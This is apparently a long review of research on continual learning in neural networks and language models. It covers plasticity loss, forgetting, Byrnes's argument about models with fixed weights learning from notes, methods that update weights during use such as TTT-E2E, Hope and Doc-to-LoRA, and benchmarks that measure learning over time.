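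With this change, networks kept their ability to learn throughout the image experiments. Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning requires a random element that ordinary training lacks. Their results make this less certain, because penalizing large weights, without adding randomness, let the ImageNet network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks, though the penalty worked less well on the scrambled digits.

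Continual backpropagation doesn't solve forgetting, and may sometimes make it worse. Its usefulness score mostly reflects the last hundred or so updates, so the algorithm might replace a unit that matters only for a skill the network hasn't used recently.

### Do large language models lose plasticity?

Dohare and colleagues used small networks because a systematic study of LLMs would have cost far too much. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages, one at a time, in repeated cycles. After each cycle they measured how quickly a copy of the model could learn a ninth language, Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse at this. The smallest began to decline after the first cycle, but a model with 83 million weights declined only after the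 seventh. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task can't be the whole cause.

The start of the decline followed a formula:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

P is the number of weights, and T is the amount of text, in blocks of 5 billion pieces. Doubling the number of weights delays the decline until after about 1.8 times as much text. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion pieces of text for a model with 1 billion weights and after 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

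Those predictions fit earlier results in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). A model of 1 billion weights trained on 3 trillion pieces of text did 2–3% worse after further training than a version trained on only 2.3 trillion. Models of 7 billion weights showed no such problem up to 3 trillion. The match may be partly a coincidence, though, because Springer and colleagues found a different mechanism. Longer pre-training made their models more fragile, so the same change to the weights destroyed more of what they had learned.

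For a model of 70 billion weights, the formula gives about 60 trillion pieces of text, more than the 15 to 40 trillion that recent open models train on. This estimate extrapolates to a model over 200 times larger than any that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested, and the effect they measured was small. If the estimate is roughly right, a large model could complete its initial training without the problem but develop it later if it kept learning for many years.

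The order of the training data can also matter. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained models of up to 1 billion weights on code, mathematics, German or Finnish before English. These models were worse at English than models trained on English throughout. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the second group saw more English, but Harwani and Zheng report that the models had largely stopped improving by the end of each half of the training. Mixing some English into the earlier training reduced the gap.

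Simple changes to training may also help. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that shrinking the weights more strongly during pre-training made language models more adaptable later. Restarting an LLM from random weights discards what it has learned, and *FIRE* (2026) found that this performed badly.

### Did researchers study the wrong problem?

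Lampinen thinks the field spent years on what turned out to be the wrong problems. Researchers mostly trained small networks on long lists of tasks and tried to stop them from forgetting earlier ones. LLMs go through several very different stages of training, from predicting web pages to reinforcement learning, and this training would fail if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before.

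Size seems to be a large part of the explanation. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) withheld a rare task from small experimental networks for up to 1,280 training steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little of the task at each encounter and forgot it before the next. Wider ones retained what they learned and built on it, because they had already mastered the common tasks, so training on those tasks changed their weights only slightly. Language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights showed the same pattern, with only the larger ones learning tasks that were both rare and complex.

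Some apparent forgetting is also easy to reverse. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, trained models to classify texts in a series of tasks, then retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's internal calculations into answers. This closed about three quarters of the performance gap between training on the tasks one at a time and training on all of them together. For models that had used replay or similar methods, it closed 96–99% of the gap. The knowledge was mostly still there, but the output layer no longer used it correctly. However, retraining that layer requires examples of the old tasks, so the result helps more to explain forgetting than to prevent it.

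Lampinen's case is strong for planned training, where developers choose the data, mix in old material and check the result before release. But in the robot experiments, large pretrained models lost most of their earlier skills when nobody replayed the old tasks. A model that learned while in use would be closer to that situation, because users don't supply corrections in a sensible order or with a balanced sample of what the model already knows.

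Even a model that never forgot would still have to work out what to learn. Lampinen thinks current models are weakest at cumulative learning, in which each lesson makes later ones easier. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts, for example, picks up the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. LLMs often learn a new task well inside the context window, but nobody has a general method for carrying what they learn beyond it.

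*Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from StarCraft II. A player can win within minutes by sending a swarm of cheap creatures into an undefended base. Good players wall off their entrances, so the attack rarely happens, but the threat of it affects how every game is played. A replay system that stores typical games may contain almost no examples of the attack, and EWC can protect knowledge of the attack only if the network has already learned it.

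*Continual Learning requires Rethinking Learning Architectures* makes a similar point about a closed road. A driver needs to see the barrier only once, and should stop avoiding the road when it reopens. Networks usually need to train on an experience several times before their weights reflect it, so the essay argues for adding a second, fast memory to the slow network. Its claim that making one network both stable and plastic is hopeless is too strong, since Marek and colleagues came close to doing so when the model had spare capacity. But their model trained on many examples of one clearly defined skill. The user who corrects "Dr Reed" to "Professor Reed" provides a single example, which could be a fact about Reed, a reason to check every academic's title, or a sign that this user cares about formality. Replay and EWC provide no way to choose between these lessons.

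## Can a model with fixed weights learn from its own notes?

A model with fixed weights can get better at a job if useful text keeps being added to its context window. An AI office assistant with the saved note "Reed is a professor" addresses Reed by the right title, and a programming agent can keep a file of mistakes to avoid. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay about what happens if nobody finds a good way to update a model's weights while it is in use, argues that context and saved memories can replace such updates "for most practical purposes". It also sketches an untested way to train models for this with reinforcement learning.

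If the essay is right, fixed weights are not a major obstacle to general AI. Steven Byrnes, who expects general AI to come from a brain-like design, thinks notes can't make up for fixed weights.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes set out his case in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026). By continual learning he means gaining new ways of understanding the world, which takes more than keeping track of facts. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a leading expert. His examples of real learners are the human brain and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that started with random weights and learned board games by playing against itself. The argument runs roughly as follows:

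1. A learner of this kind improves by changing its weights, often over millions of steps, and later changes build on earlier ones.
2. An LLM learns to imitate what such learners produce, and developers then fix its weights.
3. To go on learning as they do, the fixed network would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates while running.
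4. Training can only choose among the calculations that a transformer is able to perform. In practice, these won't include a second, very different learning algorithm running for millions of steps.
5. An LLM can therefore imitate what a learner does at a given stage, but not the long process by which the learner improves.

Byrnes imagines a transformer trained on the moves of a program that is learning the Atari game Breakout from scratch. He predicts that the transformer, once its weights were fixed, would not keep improving over the next 10 million moves until it played far better than anything it had seen. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would keep improving, because it could search through every possible program and find the learning program itself. So the argument is about what is practical, and it depends mostly on premise 4, which is a judgement that has not been proved.

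Premise 2 is incomplete for current models, because reinforcement learning rewards results instead of imitation. When a commenter pointed this out, Byrnes made the broader claim that no kind of training can teach a network with fixed weights to keep learning over the long run. He argues that the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps would produce is to carry them out, actually changing the weights.

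### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Linear algebra is the mathematics of vectors and of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Byrnes asks us to imagine removing it from an LLM's training text, along with everything that depends on it, and then putting as many textbooks on the subject as we like in the finished model's context window. He strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't directly answer, or develop the subject further.

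This is difficult because the concepts depend on one another. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line. That definition is no use to a reader who doesn't know what it means for a matrix to act on a vector. A student with the same books would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, so a sentence that baffled her in the first week might be clear by the fifth. The LLM's weights would stay the same however long it read. Byrnes adds that if the student could send her notes back to her earlier self, they wouldn't help much. Her earlier self would still have to do the learning, and textbooks are already notes of this kind.

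Nobody has run this experiment. Byrnes offers some indirect evidence, including the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on training data, and a view among mathematicians that LLMs had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. He wrote this before most of the year's AI solutions to famous open problems. Those solutions suggest that a model can get very far in mathematics before it needs the ability he says is missing, but they don't refute him, because a new proof can combine existing concepts.

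### How many steps fit into one pass?

Byrnes's prediction depends partly on how a transformer calculates. The network produces one piece of text per pass through its layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have worked out, at the current position in the text or an earlier one. Suppose a tiny transformer has two layers, each layer can do one step of arithmetic, and the network reads these made-up definitions:

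*A rill is 3. A tarn is a rill plus 4. A fell is twice a tarn. A combe is a fell minus 5. What is a combe?*

Layer 1 can compute that a tarn is 7, because the text gives the value of a rill. It can't compute a fell at the same time, because that depends on the value of a tarn. Layer 2 computes that a fell is 14, and there is no third layer to compute the combe. A longer text wouldn't help, because the network processes the extra words in parallel.

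Real LLMs have dozens of layers that each do far more than one sum, but Byrnes thinks linear algebra has too many concepts that build on one another for those layers to handle. A commenter wrote that if a network needs about one layer to imitate one weight update, 100 layers can imitate only about 100 updates in a pass, however long the context window is.

The obvious reply is that models can reason in writing, which takes many passes. The tiny transformer could write down its intermediate result and read it on the next pass:

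| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | A tarn is 7 | A fell is 14 |
| Next pass, after writing "A fell is 14" | A combe is 9 | Gives the answer, 9 |

Writing feeds a late result back into an early layer, so the longest possible chain of steps is roughly the number of layers multiplied by the number of pieces of text written. With 100 layers and 10,000 pieces, that is a million steps. Byrnes says in a footnote that replacing one pass with 10,000 passes of written reasoning changes nothing in his argument, but the extra passes remove the limit on the number of steps. Each piece of text can still carry only a limited amount of information. A choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces conveys at most about 17 bits, while even a small LLM calculates thousands of numbers at each position.

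Byrnes answers that the model's reasoning is just more text. The textbooks probably already say that a matrix can be thought of as a transformation, and the sentence is no clearer when the model writes it again. He calls the books and notes together an "extended textbook", which the model sees "with fresh eyes" on every pass. He claims that no such textbook could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

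In the tiny example, writing "A fell is 14" worked because the network could already work with numbers. Byrnes and his main critic in the discussion disagree about whether a model can keep finding statements like that, which put a new idea into terms its early layers can use at once. Byrnes thinks no such statements exist for a deep enough subject. The critic thinks they may well exist for some near-future model, though he agrees that current models would fail the linear algebra test.

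### Could training teach a fixed network to learn?

The same critic suggests that reinforcement learning could train a model to write notes that suit its own early layers. The model might try several explanations of a concept, discard the ones that don't help, and develop analogies that do. This could be slow and messy, as it was when people invented linear algebra.

He also argues that stored activations can partly substitute for changed weights. While a transformer runs, its software keeps many of the intermediate results for the text so far, and later positions use them. For example, a connection with a weight of 2 and an input of 3 gives 6. If something earlier in the context raises the input to 4.5, the result is 9, the same as a weight of 3 would give with the original input. Context can therefore have the same effect on a calculation as a weight change, at least while the text stays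 in the window. But this doesn't remove the limit on steps, because each layer can use only stored results from the layers below it. A conclusion from a late layer still has to be written out as text before an early layer can use it.

Another reply is that the weights could contain a general learning procedure instead of an understanding of linear algebra, and the activations could hold whatever understanding the procedure built up. Byrnes accepts that this is possible in principle for a network with an enormous internal memory. He doubts that training would find such a procedure, or that the procedure would run on a reasonable amount of compute. Researchers who search automatically for learning algorithms usually adjust only a handful of settings, because the search takes so much compute.

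Several research groups say they have trained networks to learn while their weights stay fixed, by having them imitate reinforcement learning programs as those programs improved. Byrnes thinks the networks mostly picked up good strategies from the programs. Similarly, someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game villain, and then beats it in five minutes, has learned about the villain but hasn't learned how to work out such strategies. He proposes a better test, which is to cut off the training examples before the program reaches its best performance and see whether the network keeps improving beyond that point.

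One commenter tried something similar on a very small scale. He trained a recurrent network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training covered 50 turns, and the network kept learning successfully until turn 100. So a network with fixed weights can apply a learning rule it acquired in training, and for more turns than the training covered. But this rule only needs a running count and average for each machine, which is very far from inventing a new concept.

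The critic's last reply concedes much to Byrnes. Automating AI research may not require concepts as new as linear algebra once was, because the field already has well-developed ideas and many easy improvements left. Byrnes's view of programming is consistent with this. He estimates that a person would have to read day and night for a century to read as much code as an LLM has, and thinks that person could then do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. If he is right, the growth in METR's time horizons is not evidence that models can learn in his sense, but it does show how much valuable work they can do without such learning.

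### What happens when models meet something new?

Two groups have trained models with large, deliberate gaps in their knowledge. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered a collection of educational web pages to keep only material that American children meet by Grade 5, at about age 11. They trained a model with 5 billion weights on what was left, then tested it on mathematics problems from various school grades. Putting three worked examples of the relevant kind of problem in the model's context window raised its accuracy from 34.0% to 36.8% on problems up to Grade 5. On harder problems, accuracy went from 6.0% to 5.9%. Written explanations didn't help either.

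These numbers support Byrnes less than they seem to, because the model also learned poorly when its weights changed. Li and colleagues gave it further training, including reinforcement learning, and its results above Grade 5 improved only modestly. It made no difference whether the problems used for reinforcement learning came from elementary school or from all grades. The experiment therefore can't show that fixed weights were the obstacle. The model was also small, saw three examples instead of a textbook, and gave answers averaging under 400 characters, which left little room for working things out in writing. Li and colleagues note that in-context learning may be weaker at this size than in leading models.

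Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used a date cutoff to keep a subject out of the training data. They trained models on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers, and asked them to write short programs in Python, a modern programming language. Each model saw a few Python programs as examples and had 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web. Every correct answer from the old-text models was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, a model saw a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus.

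That is a long way from learning to program. But the success rate rose slowly and steadily as the models became larger, and the largest, with 13 billion weights, was still small by current standards. The modern text that got through the filter, including details of the Second World War, could have raised the success rate a little, while poor scans of old books lowered it by making the training less efficient.

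In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) used a structure so arbitrary that no training text could contain it. They placed common words at random on a grid and showed the model only a long list of words, produced by moving repeatedly from one square to a neighbouring one. As the list grew, the model's activations came to reflect the layout, with neighbouring words represented in similar ways. The researchers then showed the model pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "move two squares down", and asked it to apply the rule to a new word.

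Freely downloadable models scored only about 40% on a four-by-four grid, one of their better results. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some scored above 75%. So they could often work out the rule, and they had formed a map of the grid, but they struggled to use it. Leading reasoning models, which could work through the problem in writing, sometimes succeeded, but not reliably.

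A few months later, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, improved these results without changing any weights. Before the real problem, they showed the model up to 32 complete demonstrations, each with its own arrangement of words, walk and solved examples. This helped nine models from seven families. The demonstrations shifted the internal map to a different part of the model's internal state, and the model's answers came to depend on it more, but the map didn't become any more accurate. When Matsutani and colleagues erased the map, performance fell more with demonstrations than without. Similar demonstrations also improved results on ARC-AGI puzzles, web tasks and the board game Othello.

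Some apparent failures to learn in context are therefore failures to use what the model has already worked out. Better examples can partly fix them, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on notes. But the grid results are weak evidence about learning linear algebra, because any LLM already has the concept of a grid and only has to work out which word goes where. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning probably recombines and adapts representations a model already has, whereas changing the weights could form new abstractions. The grid results are compatible with that view. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, makes the related point that working out an answer from examples doesn't always amount to learning.

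GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is probably the best result for a model using its own earlier reasoning, and it depended on preserving that reasoning between requests. But the benchmark's games are short compared with a job, and people can solve them without months of study. There is much less evidence about agents that keep memory files over weeks of work. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, complains that researchers discuss how smart agents are rather than how much they learn, and is developing tests of learning ability. A good test of Byrnes's claim would follow an agent through a long series of tasks in an unfamiliar field and check whether its notes kept making later tasks easier or stopped helping after the first few.

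### How much does the argument rule out?

Byrnes's case is strongest for long periods of original work. He imagines sealing a large group of brilliant people in a virtual world for a hundred years and having them emerge with whole new sciences. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that longer context windows might give AI systems enough continual learning to match such a group. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless over a century but might work over one minute, because people can't form many new concepts in a minute either. Most jobs fall in between. An accountant who joins a new company has to learn its customers, software and habits, and good notes could describe nearly all of these in familiar terms.

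None of the experiments tests a leading model on a large body of truly new concepts, so they don't show what would happen over longer periods. A model can take only a limited number of steps in one pass, but written reasoning gets around part of this limit, and Byrnes hasn't proved that the rest would prevent a model from learning from its notes. His prediction about linear algebra is still plausible. Even his main critic thinks more deliberate learning algorithms might be necessary before AI can take over AI research.

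Byrnes's conclusion is narrower than his title might suggest. He tells readers not to infer that LLMs are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also leaves open whether an LLM could be combined with a separate algorithm that collects its experiences and uses them to change its weights, though he says the learning would then come from that algorithm and not from imitation. He doubts that a closed group of LLMs could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. If he is right about notes but wrong to doubt this, general AI would need a new way of updating the weights, but the network could otherwise stay much as it is.

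## Can today's networks be modified to keep learning in use?

Researchers have built several networks that change their own weights as they read, and some predict text as well as ordinary transformers of the same size. Nobody has yet shown one that keeps learning a job for months. The methods below are early attempts at the separate weight-changing algorithm that Byrnes left open. They differ mainly in how much of the network changes and how long the change lasts.

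### Training on the text as it arrives

Test-time training means continuing to train a network on the material in front of it while it is in use. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, apply the idea to long texts with a method called TTT-E2E. An ordinary transformer stores results for every earlier piece of text and searches all of them each time it reads a new piece, so long texts become slow and expensive. TTT-E2E looks back over only the last 8,000 pieces. To retain something of the older text, it trains on it with the same guessing exercise as in pre-training:

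Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × gᵢ

Wᵢ stands for the weights after the i-th block of 1,000 pieces, η is the step size, and gᵢ is the average slope of the prediction error over that block. If a long file mentions "Professor Reed" on its first page, the network might give "Reed" a probability of only 1% after "Professor", which is an error of 4.6. The update raises that probability a little, so when "Professor" appears again 20,000 pieces later, the network is more likely to predict "Reed", even though the first mention is no longer in the window.

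Only the last quarter of the layers changes. Each of those layers has a second set of weights that stays fixed, so new text can't overwrite everything learned in pre-training.

In a small trial, updating a conventionally trained network in this way hardly helped, because its weights had been trained to work well without further changes. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained the starting weights with the updates in mind. For each training text, they ran through all the updates, added up the prediction errors, and adjusted the starting weights to reduce the total. This required calculating how the slopes themselves would change, which made training 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary transformer on texts of 8,000 pieces.

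The largest model had 3 billion weights and was trained on 164 billion pieces of text. On book passages of 128,000 pieces, it predicted the text slightly better than an ordinary transformer and processed it 2.7 times as fast. In a model of 760 million weights, the method cut the error from 2.827 to 2.805, which raises the typical probability of the correct next piece by about 2%. Some of the advantage appeared in the first 1,000 pieces, before any update, so it must have come from the starting weights.

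The method did very badly at exact recall. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass code in a text of 128,000 pieces, the ordinary transformer retrieved it 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6% of the time. TTT-E2E's window of 8,000 pieces covers about 6% of that text, so the model probably found the code only when it was still in the window. The updates seem to have captured the general character of the text but almost none of its arbitrary details. An office assistant might learn a company's writing style this way, but it would still need notes for details such as phone numbers.

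The learning is also temporary, because the weights return to their starting values for each new text. A provider could save the changed weights, but it would then have to store a different set for every user. A text of 128,000 pieces produces only 128 updates, while Byrnes has in mind learners that take millions of steps.

### Fast and slow weights

Google researchers have tried to make some of the changes last longer than others. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, a version of which appeared at the NeurIPS conference, describe a model called Hope that contains a chain of blocks with different update speeds. Each block adds up its corrections and applies them once every C pieces of text:

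new θ = old θ − Σ ηₜgₜ

θ stands for the block's weights, and the sum of step size times slope covers the last C pieces. θ doesn't change between updates. If three blocks had C set to 500, 2,000 and 8,000, after 8,000 pieces the fastest would have changed 16 times, the middle four times and the slowest once. An ordinary transformer is the special case of a single block that never updates.

This arrangement is meant to reduce forgetting. When new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it. In some versions, training at the slower level also sets the fast block's starting values, so knowledge the fast block has lost can return to it. Hope also replaces attention with a fast module that calculates its own step sizes and training targets from its input.

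In the most relevant experiment, models learned two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material supplied during use and then translated phrases into English. A model that relied on its context window could translate after learning either language alone, but did far worse after learning one and then the other. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the single-language results after learning both.

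Behrouz and colleagues also converted an existing model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, by making some of its blocks updatable and training it on another 15 billion pieces of text. They tested it on sorting customer queries and encyclopaedia entries into categories that were introduced a few at a time. The converted model did better than both elastic weight consolidation and the original Llama given examples in its context window.

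The largest Hope model trained from scratch, with 1.3 billion weights, averaged 58.0% on a set of common-sense tests, against 53.4% for a transformer. Removing the multi-speed blocks lowered its average by less than a point, so most of that advantage came from other parts of the design. Like TTT-E2E, the Hope model was weak at recall, scoring 41.9% on one test where the transformer scored 67.3%.

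Behrouz and colleagues write that forgetting "is not 'solved' in general", because a network of limited size has to lose something to make room. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said in *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, that the idea had been around before and that the model was probably just forgetting "a little bit less". His more serious objection is that people still prepare the data. A system that learned as people do would have to collect its own examples from experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Hope's experiments don't test this, because the researchers had already decided what there was to learn in each one.

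### Turning a document into weights

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, avoids step-by-step training when a document arrives. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, train one network to read a document and output a small set of weight changes for another. The changes take a form called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which developers already use to adjust large models cheaply:

W′ = W + αBA

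W is a table of the model's weights and stays fixed. B and A are two much smaller tables, and α controls the size of the change. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 16,000.

To train the generating network, Charakorn and colleagues compared two copies of the same LLM. One answered questions with the document in its context window. The other answered the same questions without the document, using the generated weight changes instead. The researchers adjusted the generating network to bring the second copy's output probabilities as close as possible to the first's, repeating this over a very large number of documents. The trained network could then generate weight changes for a new document in a single pass.

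Most experiments used a model with 2 billion weights. On a standard reading test, its score from the weight changes alone was 82.5% of its score with the passage in its input, and each update took less than a second. On a sample of 100 passages, the usual training method, using 100 practice questions, took more than ten minutes per passage and reached 65% of full performance. Doc-to-LoRA reached 87% in about a tenth of a second. Charakorn and colleagues expect the slower method would score higher if it had hundreds or thousands of questions.

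*Internalizer* (2026) applies the same general idea to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. With the generated changes, the model correctly predicted the next piece of an unseen document 84.9% of the time, compared with about 63% without them. Reproducing a document is easier than using what it says, but the result shows that the technique can run on a large commercial model.

Each document produces its own set of changes, so an assistant that read thousands of documents a year would accumulate thousands of sets. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a better way to combine several sets into one of the same size, by merging the generating network's internal results before it produces the final tables. How many documents one set can hold before they interfere with each other is a separate problem.

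Doc-to-LoRA is also limited by its training target, which is to make the model behave as if the document were in its context window. If Byrnes is right that a model with fixed weights couldn't learn linear algebra from textbooks in its window, a model that copied this behaviour perfectly wouldn't have learned it either. Doc-to-LoRA is valuable because it lets a model use notes faster and with less computation, but it is closer to a better way of storing notes than to a new way of learning.

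### Connections that strengthen with use

A design from the company Pathway is further from the transformer. In *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025), the language model is a network of neuron-like units, each of which interacts only with the units connected to it. While the model reads, the connections follow a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb:

new σ(i, j) = old σ(i, j) + Y(i) × X(j)

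σ(i, j) is the strength of the connection from unit i to unit j, and Y(i) and X(j) measure how active the two units are. If unit i has an activity of 0.5 and unit j then responds with 0.8, the connection gains 0.4. The rule needs no error and no backward calculation, so it can operate all the time. Kosowski and colleagues found individual connections that grew stronger whenever the text mentioned a particular concept.

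These connections serve only as a working memory, which covers at most hundreds of pieces of text. Ordinary training produces a separate set of weights, which then stay fixed. With between 10 million and 1 billion weights, Dragon Hatchling performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers on language and translation. The GPT-2 design dates from 2019, so this result is weak evidence of how Dragon Hatchling would compare with a leading model of 2026.

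| Method | What changes in use | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | Some weights in the last quarter of the layers | 3 billion weights |
| Hope | Blocks with different update speeds | 1.3 billion from scratch, 8 billion converted |
| Doc-to-LoRA | A small set of added weights for each document | 7 billion, or 284 billion for *Internalizer* |
| Dragon Hatchling | Temporary connection strengths | 1 billion weights |

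Only the document method has been applied to a model as large as those many people use, and it leaves the original network unchanged. There is far less evidence from large models for the methods that change more of the network. Tandon and colleagues found that TTT-E2E's lead over the transformer shrank as they increased the training budget, then roughly levelled off. They expect the remaining lead to hold in much larger models, but nobody has tested this.

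### Tests of learning over time

Most AI tests use separate tasks, so they can't show whether experience with one task helps with the next. Several newer tests use linked tasks.

*Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) contains 120 five-level tasks from 89 professional roles. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent works out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review, and writes a notice for customers. A submission must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items, and failing a level ends the task.

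The best system was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It cleared 42.2% of the levels and finished 20.0% of the tasks with one attempt per level. With feedback and a second attempt, those figures rose to 47.7% and 23.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cleared 33.2% of the levels with the same help. GPT-6 Astra was not among the eleven models tested.

These scores look worse than they are because a system must pass five levels in a row to finish a task. A system that passed each level 75% of the time would finish only 24% of the tasks (0.75⁵), even with perfect memory. Opus 5 passed between 66% and 86% of the levels it reached, with no steady decline from the first to the fifth. The exam also doesn't compare the agent with the same agent after its memory has been wiped. The CLE Team acknowledges that measuring what the agent learned from earlier tasks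 would require this comparison, so the 47.7% score reflects skill and learning combined.

The software that managed the agent's memory and tools made a large difference, with six models averaging 28.2% using one program and 16.8% using another. All 17 combinations of model and software kept the model's weights fixed, so there is no result yet for a system that updates its weights.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate learning from existing ability by measuring how much agents improve with experience. Its tasks include forecasting epidemics, querying databases and playing strategic games. Agents often read too much into their latest observation or failed to reuse what they had found out earlier. Leaving past experience in the context window worked better than using software designed to manage memories, but a context window eventually fills up. The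 result casts doubt on the idea that better note-keeping will solve the problem.

Researchers are also extending these tests to AI research. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a sequence of machine-learning projects and examines whether earlier projects change where the agents start on later ones, what they try and how good their final results are. The most useful next experiment would compare TTT-E2E or Hope on such a sequence with the same model using notes. Until then, lower error in predicting the text of books is weak evidence that an agent would get better at its job.

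### Did 2026 bring a solution?

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and a major bottleneck that nobody would remove within the next few years. That August, Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The publication Transformer reports that these remarks led some people to wonder whether Anthropic knew something that other researchers didn't.

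By early December 2026, no company appeared to have released a general assistant that updates its weights from everyday use. Douglas's prediction has less than a month left and looks wrong, unless notes and long context windows count as "satisfying". Counting them would be generous, because agents in *Continual Learning Bench* often failed to reuse their own discoveries. Amodei gave no date, so his remark could still prove right.

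Patel has been right about the timing so far. But the bottleneck has limited progress much less than his warning might have suggested, since models with fixed weights have gone from completing tasks of about an hour to completing tasks of about a week. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected something like this, arguing that LLMs could have a "transformational impact" without continual learning. Patel's claim was about truly general intelligence, though, and a model can finish a longer task without keeping what it learned once the task is over.

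Narrower systems have come closer to learning in use. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature for adapting to changes in production, announced in June by MVTec, which makes image-recognition software for factories. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual-learning methods on five years of data from the engineering company Bosch. Over that period, 25 product configurations appeared in the data, and models had to learn each new one without getting worse at the old ones. The continual-learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, but the study used past data rather than a working installation.

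Factories are a favourable setting, so success at Bosch doesn't mean that the same methods are nearly ready for LLMs. A manufacturer eventually learns the right answer, because the machine either breaks down or doesn't, and can test an updated model on the old products before using it. A general assistant receives corrections that are ambiguous or mistaken, on subjects its developer never thought to test.

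### Extension or replacement?

Most of these methods would extend today's networks rather than replace them if they succeeded. Doc-to-LoRA is the clearest case because it adds to an ordinary LLM without changing the rest, much like the add-on module that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested. TTT-E2E and Hope make a larger change by removing the distinction between training and use, but they still calculate the slope of an error and adjust the weights to reduce it. With its updates switched off, TTT-E2E's slightly altered transformer had almost the same error as the standard one, 2.825 against 2.827.

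Cost is another reason to extend today's networks. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would much rather convert it than start again. Behrouz and colleagues have already converted Llama, and Tandon and colleagues think TTT-E2E could also start from a finished transformer, which would avoid most of its slow training. If either method worked at full scale, the first commercial version would probably be a modified LLM.

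Dragon Hatchling would replace the transformer but not deep learning, because backpropagation still produces its permanent weights. Its Hebbian changes fade after a few hundred pieces of text. They would have to last for months and build up new skills to replace backpropagation too.

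## Would learning from action or video succeed where text falls short?

Most networks that change their own weights in use still learn from human-written text. Rich Sutton and Yann LeCun think this is the wrong material. Sutton wants an agent to learn from the results of its own actions, while LeCun wants a network to learn how the world behaves mainly by watching video. Both would keep neural networks, and both now have companies built around their ideas.

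### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton's case rests on the big world hypothesis, which he and his former student Khurram Javed set out in 2024. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". An agent that small can't store the best response to every situation. A courier who could remember only 1,000 of a city's million addresses, for example, would do best to replace old ones with new ones as her round moved to new streets. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) argues that faster computers wouldn't remove the problem, because an agent is part of its environment, which always has greater capacity.

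Sutton and Javed conclude that no set of training data will ever cover enough, even if computers generate it. They gave Sequoia Capital the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. To produce training data for it, engineers would first have to work out how such a drone should fly, which they wouldn't have to do if the drone learned from its own flights. Their interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained their systems mostly in simulators. Javed replied that engineers must have kept correcting those simulators whenever they didn't match real roads, and that he wants the agent to do this itself.

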